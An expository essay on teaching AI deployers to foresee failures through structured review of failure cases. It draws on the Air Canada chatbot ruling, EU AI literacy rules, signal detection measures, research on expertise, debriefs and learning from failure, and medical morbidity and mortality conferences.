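# Teaching AI deployers through structured review of failure cases

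## Deployers and the claim that studying failures improves their foresight

In AI governance, a deployer is an organisation, or the people in it, that uses an AI system under its own authority. Examples include a hospital that uses AI software to read scans and an airline that puts a chatbot on its website. The underlying model is usually built by a different company, the developer. Deployers seldom know much about how the developer trained the model, but they choose where to use it and what it may do there, and those choices affect which of its errors cause harm.

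One proposal for helping deployers choose better is to teach them from past failures. Participants study a failure case, which is a written account of one occasion on which an AI system behaved in a way its deployer did not want, with the context, the sequence of events and the outcome. They work through the case in a structured review, a guided discussion in fixed steps. The approach is modeled on two older forms of professional teaching. In medicine, clinicians hold regular morbidity and mortality conferences to review deaths and complications. Business schools use the case method, in which students discuss a described situation and must decide what to do. The hope is that deployers will learn to anticipate failures, that is, to say beforehand where and how an AI system is likely to misbehave.

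### What deployers decide

A deployer has to decide which tasks to give a system, which permissions to grant it, and which checks to put around it. Governments have issued guidance on these decisions for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and act through other software. In January 2026, Singapore launched IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations that deploy agents, according to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework has sections on determining suitable use cases and on defining agents' limits and permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), writing with international partners, advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and only on low-risk tasks, with strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight.

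Following this kind of advice takes some foresight. Someone must judge which tasks are low-risk before limiting an agent to them. Testing helps, but no deployer can test every input a system will receive, so someone must also guess which ones to test.

### The Air Canada chatbot

A dispute over a plane ticket shows how ordinary these decisions can be. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares offered after a death in the immediate family. According to its answer, a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduction by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Two words in the answer linked to another page of the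 site, which ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and corresponded with the airline over the following months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

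Air Canada let its chatbot state the rule as well as link to it, and a wrong answer could cost a customer money. The ruling mentions no check of the chatbot's answers against the airline's own policy pages. Before launch, the airline could have asked which answers might lead a customer to spend money, where the authoritative text for each one was, and whether the chatbot agreed with it. It could also have asked who would make sure the chatbot's answers changed when a policy page did. None of this requires knowing how a model works. An employee with the bereavement page open could have put a dozen questions to the chatbot in an hour. That might not have caught the error, since some chatbots word their answers afresh each time and can get a question right in one conversation but wrong in another.

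Such questions are easy to write after the ruling. It is disputed whether people who have studied this case and others like it would think of the right questions for a system that has not failed yet.

### The European Union's definition and its literacy duty

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a deployer as a person, public authority, agency or other body "using an AI system under its authority", excluding personal, non-professional use. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces this definition from the amended Act. The Act's nearest term for a developer is "provider", which also covers an organisation that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. A company that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own brand may therefore be both provider and deployer.

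According to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*, Article 4 of the Act also required providers and deployers, from 2 February 2025, to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who handle AI systems on their behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

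In July 2026 the EU weakened that duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must still take account of people's knowledge and experience and of the context of use, but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The recitals, which set out the legislators' reasons, cite stakeholders' view that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data on the burden it placed on smaller firms. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* gives 3 August as the date national authorities were due to begin enforcing Article 4, so on that timetable they never had the stronger wording to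 enforce.

The law so far gives deployers little help in working out what kind of training works. The amended Article 4 obliges the Commission to publish practical examples, and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to adopt recommendations with common objectives. Member states presented their work on AI literacy at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports no adopted recommendations. The Commission does keep a repository of more than 40 literacy initiatives from companies and public bodies. It checks the entries for minimum standards of transparency and reliability, but states that publication implies neither endorsement nor evaluation. A course built on failure cases could plausibly count as a measure under Article 4, but the article does not require the deployer to find out whether the course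 improved anyone's judgment.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that structured review of failure cases improves deployers' foresight depends on four premises. Each needs its own evidence, and a course can fail on any one of them.

The cases must resemble the failures that a deployer will meet, and the resemblance can be in the details or in the underlying cause. The Air Canada case involved an airline's chatbot and a fare, but the underlying problem was that an organisation published the same rule in two places and did not keep them in agreement. That could also happen to a benefits office whose agent fills in claim forms. A deployer can test this premise by listing the kinds of failure that the course covers, logging what goes wrong over the following year, and counting how many of the logged failures are of those kinds. The premise would be false for that deployer if most were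 of other kinds, or if the cases described weaknesses that newer models no longer have. One reason to doubt the premise is that AI incident databases, the public collections from which a teacher would naturally draw, contain only what somebody noticed and reported.

For failure review to improve deployers' foresight, it must find the real causes. The Air Canada ruling is a poor source for this because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, an employee may have written it into a script years earlier, or the system may have retrieved an out-of-date page. Each cause would call for a different remedy, and a group discussing the ruling could settle confidently on any of them. The tribunal did not need to identify the cause because it was deciding whether the airline had taken reasonable care. To test whether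 reviews find causes, a researcher could give groups a set of failures without revealing the causes, which engineers had already established by changing one thing and seeing the error disappear. The premise that reviews find the real causes fails if the groups usually name the wrong cause, or if separate groups given the same file disagree about the cause. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning it, is another reason for doubt.

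Participants must be able to apply the lesson to new situations that look different, which psychologists call transfer. Someone who has studied the airline case will probably think to check the next customer-service chatbot for wrong refund terms. It would be more useful if the same person, reviewing a proposal for an agent that schedules hospital appointments, asked whether the clinic's booking rules exist in two versions. A fair test therefore uses proposals that share an underlying weakness with the studied cases but don't resemble them on the surface. If trained people did better than untrained people only on proposals that looked like the cases, they would have learned little beyond the cases themselves.

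Studying failures improves participants' foresight only if they get better at telling uses that will fail from uses that will go well. A month of reading about disasters could instead make them suspicious of everything, so that they catch more failures but also object to more uses that would have gone well.

Some of the premises matter more than others. A deployer might manage for a while without knowing the real causes of failures if it knew the failure pattern, meaning the type of input or situation in which a given system errs unusually often. A manager who knows that the chatbot gets refund rules wrong can take refund questions away from it without knowing why it errs. Some of what experienced people know may be of this sort, a tacit risk judgment, which is a skill at sensing what may go wrong that they cannot fully put into rules. But when the developer updates the model, a manager who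 does not know the cause can find out whether the old pattern still holds only by testing again. Discernment seems necessary from the start, because if participants end up only more wary, a one-line instruction to be careful might have done as much as the course.

### Five things a course might improve

Organisers who report that a course worked may mean any of five things, and the easiest to measure are the least relevant to what a deployer needs.

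Awareness is the easiest effect to measure. After the course, participants agree more strongly that AI systems can produce confident errors, or report in a questionnaire that they feel better prepared. These answers matter a little, because a person who has never heard that a chatbot can misstate a company's policy will not check for that error. But almost anyone who has just spent an afternoon on AI failures will give the expected answers.

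In a more demanding exercise, participants list the harms that a proposed system might cause, and the organisers count them. A higher count sometimes reflects more foresight, but participants can also raise it by writing down everything that comes to mind, because they lose no points for harms that would never happen. A list of twenty dangers for the Air Canada chatbot would not have helped the airline if a mismatch between the chatbot's answers and the policy pages was nineteenth on the list or missing from it.

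Accuracy in predicting errors is the measure closest to anticipation as defined above. Participants see a set of proposed uses of a system, or particular inputs to it, and predict which will go wrong. The organisers already know the answers or find them out afterwards by running the system. Both false alarms and missed failures count against the participant. This is harder to arrange than a questionnaire because somebody has to establish what the system does in every case, including those where nothing goes wrong.

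Predicting an AI system's errors is useful to deployers only if it improves their reliance decisions, which are choices about whether to act on the system's output. These decisions can fail through over-reliance, which is accepting wrong output, or under-reliance, which is rejecting correct output. People may predict errors well in a classroom and then approve the same output at work because the queue is long or a colleague has already signed it off. Reliance can also improve without better prediction, as when a checking rule helps people who could not say which outputs were likely to be wrong.

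Incidents in use are the outcome deployers ultimately care about and the hardest one to learn from. Any one organisation has few incidents, and the number varies a lot from year to year. If incidents occur independently, a deployer that averages two a year will have one or none in about four years out of ten by chance, so a single good year after a course is weak evidence that the course worked. The count also changes for reasons unrelated to foresight. The developer may release a better model. Staff who have just learned what an incident is may report more of them, which makes the course look harmful. The organisation may also use AI less, which reduces both incidents and benefits.

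Improving one of these measures may not improve the next. A study that shows greater awareness therefore supports a claim of fewer incidents only if there is also evidence for the steps in between.

### Discrimination and threshold

A person may catch more failures because they have better discrimination, which is the ability to tell uses that will fail from uses that will not. They may also catch more because they are warier and have a lower threshold, meaning they need less suspicion before flagging a use as risky. A count of caught failures therefore cannot distinguish discerning people from wary ones.

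In a hypothetical example, a group of deployers reviews 100 proposed uses of AI systems, of which 20 would fail and 80 would go well. Before any training, they flag 8 of the failing uses and 16 of the sound ones. After course A, they flag 14 of the failing uses and 38 of the sound ones. After course B, they also flag 14 of the failing uses, but still only 16 of the sound ones.

Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics with early uses in radar, provides a measure of discrimination called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Its ingredients are the hit rate, which is the share of failing uses that people flag, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound uses that they flag. The formula is

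d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of one half gives a z of 0, a proportion of 0.84 gives about 1, and a proportion of 0.16 gives about −1. Before training, the hit rate is 8/20, or 0.40, and the false alarm rate is 16/80, or 0.20. Their z values are −0.253 and −0.842, and the difference is about 0.59.

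| | Failing uses flagged (of 20) | Sound uses flagged (of 80) | z(hit rate) | z(false alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 16 | −0.253 | −0.842 | 0.59 |
| After course A | 14 | 38 | 0.524 | −0.063 | 0.59 |
| After course B | 14 | 16 | 0.524 | −0.842 | 1.37 |

The formula is based on a model in which every proposed use gives a person some impression of how risky it is. Failing uses seem riskier on average, but the impressions overlap, so some sound uses look alarming and some failing ones look harmless. The person flags any use that seems riskier than the threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impressions from failing and sound uses, so a d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell them apart. Course A left d′ unchanged but lowered the threshold from 0.84 to 0.06 standard deviations above the average sound use, so people flagged more uses of both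 kinds. Course B more than doubled d′ without changing the threshold.

Participants flag 14 of the 20 failing uses after either course, so a test with only failing uses would make the courses look equally good. The courses differ in how well participants judge the sound uses, so any test of the claim has to include uses that go well. The number of correct answers is not a safe substitute for d′ either, because a person who never flagged anything would get 80 of the 100 uses right, while participants get 72 right before training, 56 after course A and 78 after course B.

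Course A may still be useful. Compared with no training, it catches 6 more failing uses but raises 22 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed failure does more than about four times as much harm as a needless objection. In a hospital, it may well do that much harm. But a manager can lower the threshold in a minute, without any cases, by telling staff to flag more, so a result like course A's would not support the claim that studying failures teaches people where failures lie.

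The calculation of d′ assumes that impressions of failing uses and of sound uses are equally spread out. If they are not, d′ can shift when only the threshold has moved. Researchers can guard against this by asking for a graded risk rating instead of a yes or no, which lets them compare hits and false alarms at several thresholds.

How often a flag is correct also depends on the share of uses that fail, which d′ does not take into account. Suppose that only 20 uses in 1,000 would fail and that people flag at the same rates as after course B. They would catch 14 of the failing uses and flag 196 sound ones, or 14 false alarms for every failing use caught. After course A, there would be about 33 false alarms per catch. When failures are that rare, even a good judge's flag is a reason to test the proposed use before launch, but seldom a sufficient reason to forbid it.

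## How risk judgment is learned from examples

A course can raise d′ partly by teaching rules, such as checking whether an organisation keeps the same policy in two places. But teaching with cases is appealing partly because examples might also teach the tacit risk judgment that the rules leave out.

### Tacit knowledge and recognition

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it.

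If the people with the best judgment cannot say what they are responding to, a written failure case may leave out the details that matter most. Asking them about specific incidents can recover some of the details that general questions miss. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. The researchers then asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. However, these nurses had real skill, and later tests could show whether they had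 been right about an infant.

The psychologist Gary Klein began his research with commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list and compare options. In the 1980s he and two colleagues found that the commanders usually came up with only one option, although the researchers had expected them to weigh one against another. Klein explains this with the recognition-primed decision model. A commander recognizes a fire as a familiar type, which suggests both what to do and what should happen next. The commander then imagines carrying out the action in the building at hand and goes ahead if it seems to work, or else modifies it or turns to the next most plausible action. If the fire does not behave as expected, that is a sign that the commander has misread it.

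A deployer could reason the same way. Suppose a manager at a benefits office is reviewing a proposal for an agent that fills in claim forms, and recognises an old problem, a rule that exists in two versions. The manager expects the agent's version of the rule and the official guidance to differ after the policy changes, and knows to look for guidance pages with different dates. The manager then imagines a claimant applying the day after a change and follows the form through the office to see who would notice a mistake.

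It is unclear how many cases a person needs to learn to judge risk. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, but a child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either. A course with a dozen cases can work only if learning to recognise AI failures is more like learning to tell dogs from cats than like mastering chess.

### When intuition deserves trust

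Klein, who had spent much of his career studying the successes of intuitive judgment, wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, who was best known for experiments that showed it going wrong. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. In their view, people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a similar consensus among researchers that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

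A regular environment can still contain a lot of chance. Poker is regular because better players win more over time. Stock picking mostly isn't, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. His intuition seemed excellent, but he checked it by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he had picked out.

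Kahneman and Klein's conditions can be applied to AI task by task, although they were not writing about AI. A clerk who checks invoice totals copied by an AI system against the originals finds out within seconds whether each total is right, hundreds of times a week. If the system tends to misread handwritten figures, the clerk will soon know. A manager who approves new uses of AI gets much less feedback, and gets it later. With 20 proposals a year, of which a fifth would fail, the manager would see at most four failures a year, and each could take months to come to light. In the Air Canada case, three months passed between the chatbot's wrong answer and an employee's admission that it was misleading, even though the customer pursued the matter. Nobody finds out when a manager blocks a use that would have gone well, so a manager who objects to everything may come to overestimate their own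 judgment. Developers also update their models, and cues that were valid for one version may be useless for the next.

One person's risk judgment may be reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule in the professions. Auditors, for instance, can be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. A deployer might likewise have a good sense of when a summarising tool will drop a caveat but no sense of what an agent with a purchasing budget will do. Confidence is a poor guide to which intuitions are correct, because correct and incorrect ones feel the same. It often depends on how coherent the information is rather than how good it is, so a well-written failure case can make readers overconfident.

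Studying cases can make up for a lack of experience more easily than for an environment with few stable patterns. Kahneman and Klein suggest that fireground commanders learn partly from fires they have only imagined or discussed, so a manager who sees four failures a year could presumably gain something from reading about forty. But if a new model's errors are unrelated to those of its predecessors, reading forty cases about the predecessors will raise the manager's confidence more than their accuracy.

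### The radiation problem and transfer

Even a valid lesson helps only if people think of it when it applies. The best-known demonstration is a set of experiments that psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980 and 1983. They gave students a problem about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of students found it unaided.

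Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a whole army would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups, which converge on the fortress by different roads. About 30% of these students solved the tumour problem. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, the total rose to about 75%. Nearly half of the students could therefore use the story but did not think to use it without the hint.

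A test at the end of a course on AI failures has the hint built in, because participants know that the cases are relevant. At work nobody gives them the hint, and a manager reviewing an appointment-scheduling agent has no particular reason to think of an airline's refund policy. To measure foresight, a researcher would therefore do better to test participants some weeks later, with proposals that arrive as ordinary work. A deployer could also supply the hint itself, for example by adding a line to its approval form for naming the past failure that the proposal most resembles. This might help more than adding ten cases to the course, although it would be harder to use than Gick and Holyoak's hint. Their students had just read the one story they needed, while a manager would have to search through many half-remembered ones. Having people compare two cases while they learn also makes transfer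 more likely.

What people remember from a case affects how widely they can apply it. Neal, Godley and colleagues, in *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, distinguish rule learning from exemplar learning. A rule learner draws a general principle from the incidents, such as "two copies of a policy will come to differ". An exemplar learner remembers the incidents themselves and judges a new situation by its similarity to them. Exemplar learning fits the tacit skill that Klein describes and can work for people who can't state the rule, but it is little help when a new situation looks different from the remembered incidents.

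### Stories about other people's failures

One of the experiments closest to a course on failure cases is Joung, Hesketh and Neal's (2006) *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, which studied 59 experienced firefighters training for incident command. The researchers wrote case studies based on real events. One group read versions in which the commanders made errors with severe consequences, and the other read about the same incidents managed without errors. The researchers then compared how well the two groups adapted to new situations, and found "some support" for the idea that people learn better from others' errors than from their successes.

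This is encouraging for failure cases because the stories were about strangers and the readers were practitioners, but the evidence is limited. If the researchers split the firefighters evenly, each group had about 30 people, and an experiment of that size reliably detects only large differences, of around 0.7 standard deviations or more. The experiment also compared two kinds of story without a no-story group, so it cannot show how much either kind helps. Finally, the firefighters already had years of fires to connect the stories to, while many deployers have little comparable experience with AI.

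*Learning From Others' Failures* (Bledow, Carette and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to management in a later experiment. Participants thought more thoroughly about stories of managers' failures than about success stories, and transferred more of what they learned from them. The effect was strongest among participants who already believed that failures are worth learning from. An organisation that sends only volunteers to a course on failure cases may therefore see better results than one that sends everybody.

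### Reviewing one's own performance

Research on structured review is much more plentiful where people discuss something they have just done themselves. The usual name for this is a debrief or after-action review, and the US Army has used it for decades. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled the results of 46 samples with a total of 2,136 individuals or teams. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. (It is a different quantity from the d′ of signal detection theory.)

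Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement, but the figure is a shift in rank. With a d of 0.67, the average debriefed performer does better than about 75% of the comparison group instead of 50%. That is still a large effect for sessions that averaged 18 minutes. Without three samples with unusually large effects, the average falls to 0.54. Effects were smaller in studies that measured performance objectively (0.58) than in those that relied on subjective ratings (1.07). Many of the studies did not assign participants at random. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) found a somewhat higher average of about 0.8.

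Debriefs with a facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, against 0.25 for those without one. But only two samples had no facilitator, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a deployer needs to pay for one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also couldn't determine how much structure a debrief needs, because almost all of the debriefs whose format they could classify had at least a moderate amount.

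Debriefing research also bears on whether a course should cover successes. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) studied 98 soldiers on a navigation course in an elite unit of the Israeli army. Each soldier memorised a route, walked it alone without a map, and then spent about 14 minutes reviewing the exercise with a commander. In one company, commanders asked only about failures, as was customary. In the other, they also asked about the decisions that had led to success. Over three exercises in the second week, the average score rose from 54.4 to 71.3 in the company that reviewed only failures and from 46.4 to 76.4 in the company that reviewed both.

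That is a gain of 30 points against 17, but there are reasons to be careful with it. The army did not let the researchers assign soldiers individually, so the study compared two companies, and any other difference between them could have affected the result. The company that gained more also started lower and had more room to improve. The reported F of 3.795 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.055, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

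The interviews better explain why successes might need a review. Ellis and Davidi asked ten soldiers from each company to explain one success and one failure. Before the change in method, soldiers in both companies named about seven causes and outcomes for a failure and about four for a success. A week later, soldiers who had reviewed successes named about seven for a success too, while the others still named four. People do not seem to ask why something went well unless somebody makes them. This matters for deployers because someone who has studied only failures cannot learn which features of those failures are also common in successful uses. For example, the Air Canada case involved a chatbot that answered questions about money, but such chatbots presumably appear in many uninteresting successes as well.

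The soldiers' results do not conflict with those of Joung and colleagues, because the two experiments made different comparisons. The firefighters seemed to learn more from reading about errors than about successes. The soldiers seemed to learn more when they reviewed failures and successes together than when they reviewed failures alone. A casebook of both failures and successes could fit both findings, although neither experiment tested one.

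Research on debriefing only partly supports teaching from other people's failures. It shows that a short guided discussion in a few steps can improve performance. But a debriefed soldier remembers what the path looked like, what he considered at each turn and why he chose wrongly, while the reader of a case knows only what its writer recorded. The soldier also navigates again the next day, so he applies the lesson to a very similar task and soon discovers whether it was the right one. A deployer who has studied the Air Canada ruling may wait a year for a proposal to which it applies. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli define a debrief as requiring participants to reflect actively on specific events or performance episodes, and a seminar on another company's chatbot would probably not have qualified. The evidence applies best to a deployer that reviews its own incidents with the staff involved.

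### Why other people's failures may be easier to learn from

In one respect, people may learn more from a stranger's failure than from their own. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies in which 1,674 participants answered questions with two possible answers and were then told whether they were right. In one version, participants guessed which of two symbols in an invented script stood for an animal. Because there were only two options, either kind of feedback revealed the correct answer. Participants then answered reworded versions of the same questions, such as which symbol stood for a non-living object. Those who had been told they were wrong learned less than those who had been told they were right.

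More than 300 telemarketers took a version of the test about customer service. According to The Ladders, they scored 62% after success and 48% after failure, which is no better than guessing. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue that failure threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. In another study, half of the participants watched someone else play, and these observers learned as much from the player's failures as from the player's successes. Similarly, SmartBrief's *Why we learn best when others fail* describes research in which heart surgeons learned more from colleagues' failures than from their own.

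Other researchers have also found that people learn less from failure than from success, and have found ways to reduce the difference. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 260 participants each. When participants earned money for each correct answer, those who had first succeeded did much better on the test than those who had first failed (d = 1.23). When participants instead started with a sum and lost money for each error, with the same resulting pay, the difference shrank to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant. In the other experiment, explicitly stating the correct answer reduced the difference from 0.71 to 0.31, but this result is less certain because the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.084).

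*Learning from failure* (2024), which reports six experiments with 1,306 participants, points to a remedy closer to structured review. When the task followed a rule and participants received a short explanation of it after the feedback, the disadvantage of having failed disappeared, and in some conditions those who had failed learned new material better. Reporting only that a chatbot gave a wrong answer is like giving feedback without the explanation. A review that also explains what caused the error could avoid the problem, if the explanation is correct.

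*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* disputes what the original experiments measured. It argues that people who learned nothing may stick to their first guess. For example, someone who guessed that symbol A was the animal would later say that symbol B is the non-living object. That answer counts as correct if the person was told the first guess was right, and as incorrect if told it was wrong. Two groups that learned equally little would therefore get different scores.

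A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let L be the share of people who learn the answer, and let c be the probability that someone who has not learned it sticks to the first guess. The expected scores are

after success: L + (1 − L) × c

after failure: L + (1 − L) × (1 − c)

If L is 0.39 and c is 0.67 in both groups, the scores are 80% and 59%. The Ladders gives the same scores for one of the experiments with symbols, so a gap of that size could arise even if both groups had learned the same amount. The commentary also describes an experiment that reproduced the effect without feedback. In *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently"*, the original researchers accept that consistent answering explains the results of some experiments of this type, but not of their own. More recently, *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) names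 both a tendency to stay with one's first intuition and a motive to tune out as obstacles in this task.

The dispute matters less for teaching with strangers' failures, because observers have neither wounded pride nor a first guess of their own to stick to. Under either explanation, they should learn as well from failures as from successes, but not better. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2022) also note that learning from others is often weaker than learning from one's own experience, because it is less emotionally involving. The experimental task, remembering which of two symbols is an animal, is far simpler than foreseeing where an agent will go wrong.

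### ShadowBox training

ShadowBox is a training method that tries to give people some first-hand experience through other people's cases. Neil Hintze, a New York fire officer, devised it, and Klein and colleagues developed it further. Learners read an account of a difficult situation that pauses at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts saw that they had missed. By comparing the two sets of reasons, learners pick up some of the experts' tacit knowledge without needing an expert in the room.

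Klein and Joseph Borders evaluated the method with American military personnel and found that training brought their rankings closer to the experts' rankings. This is a reasonable measure if the experts are right. Fireground commanders plausibly are, since they have the regular environment and long practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. A panel of AI managers might have neither, and learners who came to agree with the panel could be learning its mistakes. For some questions about AI, though, course organisers do not need a panel, because they can run the system on the inputs in question and show learners what it did.

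Fishbach reports that people who try to answer a question before seeing the answer learn more than people who see both at once. But a learner who predicts that a chatbot will handle refunds correctly, and then reads that it did not, has failed personally and may tune out in the way that Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe. In a course on AI failures, explaining the error immediately could help keep the benefit of predicting first while making learners less likely to tune out. The organisers would also need to include some cases in which the system worked, or learners would soon find that they could always be right by predicting failure.

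## Morbidity and mortality conferences in medicine

The morbidity and mortality (M&M) conference falls between a debrief, in which people review what they have just done, and a course on failure cases, which deals with the actions of strangers. A few people in the room treated the patient, and the rest do similar work in the same hospital and learn from a colleague's case. Doctors have held these meetings for about a century, so there is a long record of what regular failure review does and doesn't achieve.

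### Origins in surgery

Ernest Amory Codman, an American surgeon, tracked complications and deaths at his institution in the early 1900s. Churchill, Murphy and Smith (2020), in *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*, credit him with the idea of an end-result card, which would list the problems and errors in a case for a committee to follow up. Other doctors resisted because they did not want to involve people from outside the medical community. But surgeons and anaesthetists were soon discussing complicated cases at regular meetings, and other specialties followed.

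Many doctors must now take part in morbidity and mortality conferences. American surgical training programmes have had to hold them weekly since 1983, according to The Hospitalist's *Deaths, Complications Missed in Meetings*. The French health authorities made them mandatory in high-risk specialties in 2010, as Lecoanet, Vidal-Trecan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*.

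The conferences began as a way of teaching surgeons, and hospitals now also use them to find and fix problems in how they deliver care. A hospital that rewrites a protocol after a death may become safer even if nobody at the meeting gets better at foreseeing failures. Much of the research on the conferences is about this kind of improvement, so it is only indirect evidence on whether reviewing failures improves foresight.

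### How a session works

Conference formats vary widely between hospitals and even between departments. *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Pang, Rousseau-Blass and Pang, 2018) describes a structured format and illustrates it with a fictionalised case from a veterinary hospital. A ten-year-old mare had an MRI scan under general anaesthesia, and her blood oxygen fell sharply while she was recovering.

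In the traditional model, a designated doctor often chose the case by picking a death more or less at random. Churchill and colleagues found that recent work favours choosing cases from a mandatory reporting system and looking for preventable failures in the system of care. One group of surgeons proposed sorting all cases by whether they succeeded or failed and whether that outcome was expected, then discussing the unexpected successes and failures. The veterinarians chose the mare because several factors had contributed to her emergency and because her case illustrated an important point of physiology.

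A clinician involved in the case, often a trainee, then presents it. Pang and colleagues recommend the SBAR format (situation, background, assessment and recommendations). The presenter states the problem in a sentence or two, gives the relevant history and timeline, analyses what happened and why, reviews the published research, and suggests how to prevent a recurrence. The mare's case took 15 minutes to present and 10 to discuss, in front of about 30 people.

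Many hospitals analyse an adverse event with a fishbone diagram, in which the event is the head of the fish and each bone is a possible contributing factor, such as equipment, procedures or staffing. Participants can fill it in by asking "why?" about five times. In one veterinary case, a mare was not getting enough air while staff moved her from the scanner, because the teams moving her had misunderstood one another and someone had deflated the cuff of her breathing tube too early. This happened because the anaesthetist was covering cases on both sides of the hospital and was not there when the move began. The anaesthetist was covering both sides because a second anaesthetist was away. That absence was planned, and an email had already warned the heads of service that anaesthesia would be short-staffed. A group that stopped at the cuff would have blamed one person and never asked why the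 hospital scheduled the scan for that morning.

The recommendations should state who will do what and by when. In *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023) warn against conclusions such as "be more careful next time" and advise groups to discuss what would help people to be careful.

Conferences neglect follow-up more often than any other step. Some hospitals spend the first five or ten minutes of each meeting on earlier action plans, and others give the plans to a quality committee. But in *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, François, Prate and colleagues (2016) found that only eight of the 59 French conferences they studied checked on earlier decisions at each meeting.

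### From blame to systems

The sociologist Charles Bosk, who studied surgical training, described the traditional conference as "putting on the hair shirt of professional responsibility". Doctors accounted for their errors in front of colleagues, and the discussion centred on what an individual had done. Safety researchers have long argued that doctors should instead ask which conditions made the error likely. Seth Landefeld, a physician quoted in UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003), thought doctors still focused on individuals instead of looking at "the entire stage within which we operate".

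A structured format helps conferences identify system errors, but only gradually. De Vos and colleagues describe a paediatric surgery department that restructured its conference to look for such errors. The department had attributed nearly all failures to individuals before the change, and it still attributed 79% to them afterwards. In the French conferences, 91% of discussions covered clinical practice and 49% covered communication or organisation.

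Looking for failures can also make a meeting feel more hostile. Lecoanet and colleagues asked participants whether their conference avoided blame. Where the conference did not examine failures, 49% fully agreed, compared with 34% where it examined them without analysing their causes. The researchers suggest that thorough analysis largely removes this difference, but their figures do not support that very well. The share was still only about 36% in conferences that analysed failures thoroughly.

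Thorough analysis also takes time that few departments have. François and colleagues cite an estimate that investigating a single case before the meeting takes 35 hours. They observed 59 conferences. Participants searched for the underlying causes of failures in 25 of them and used a structured method to do so in only three.

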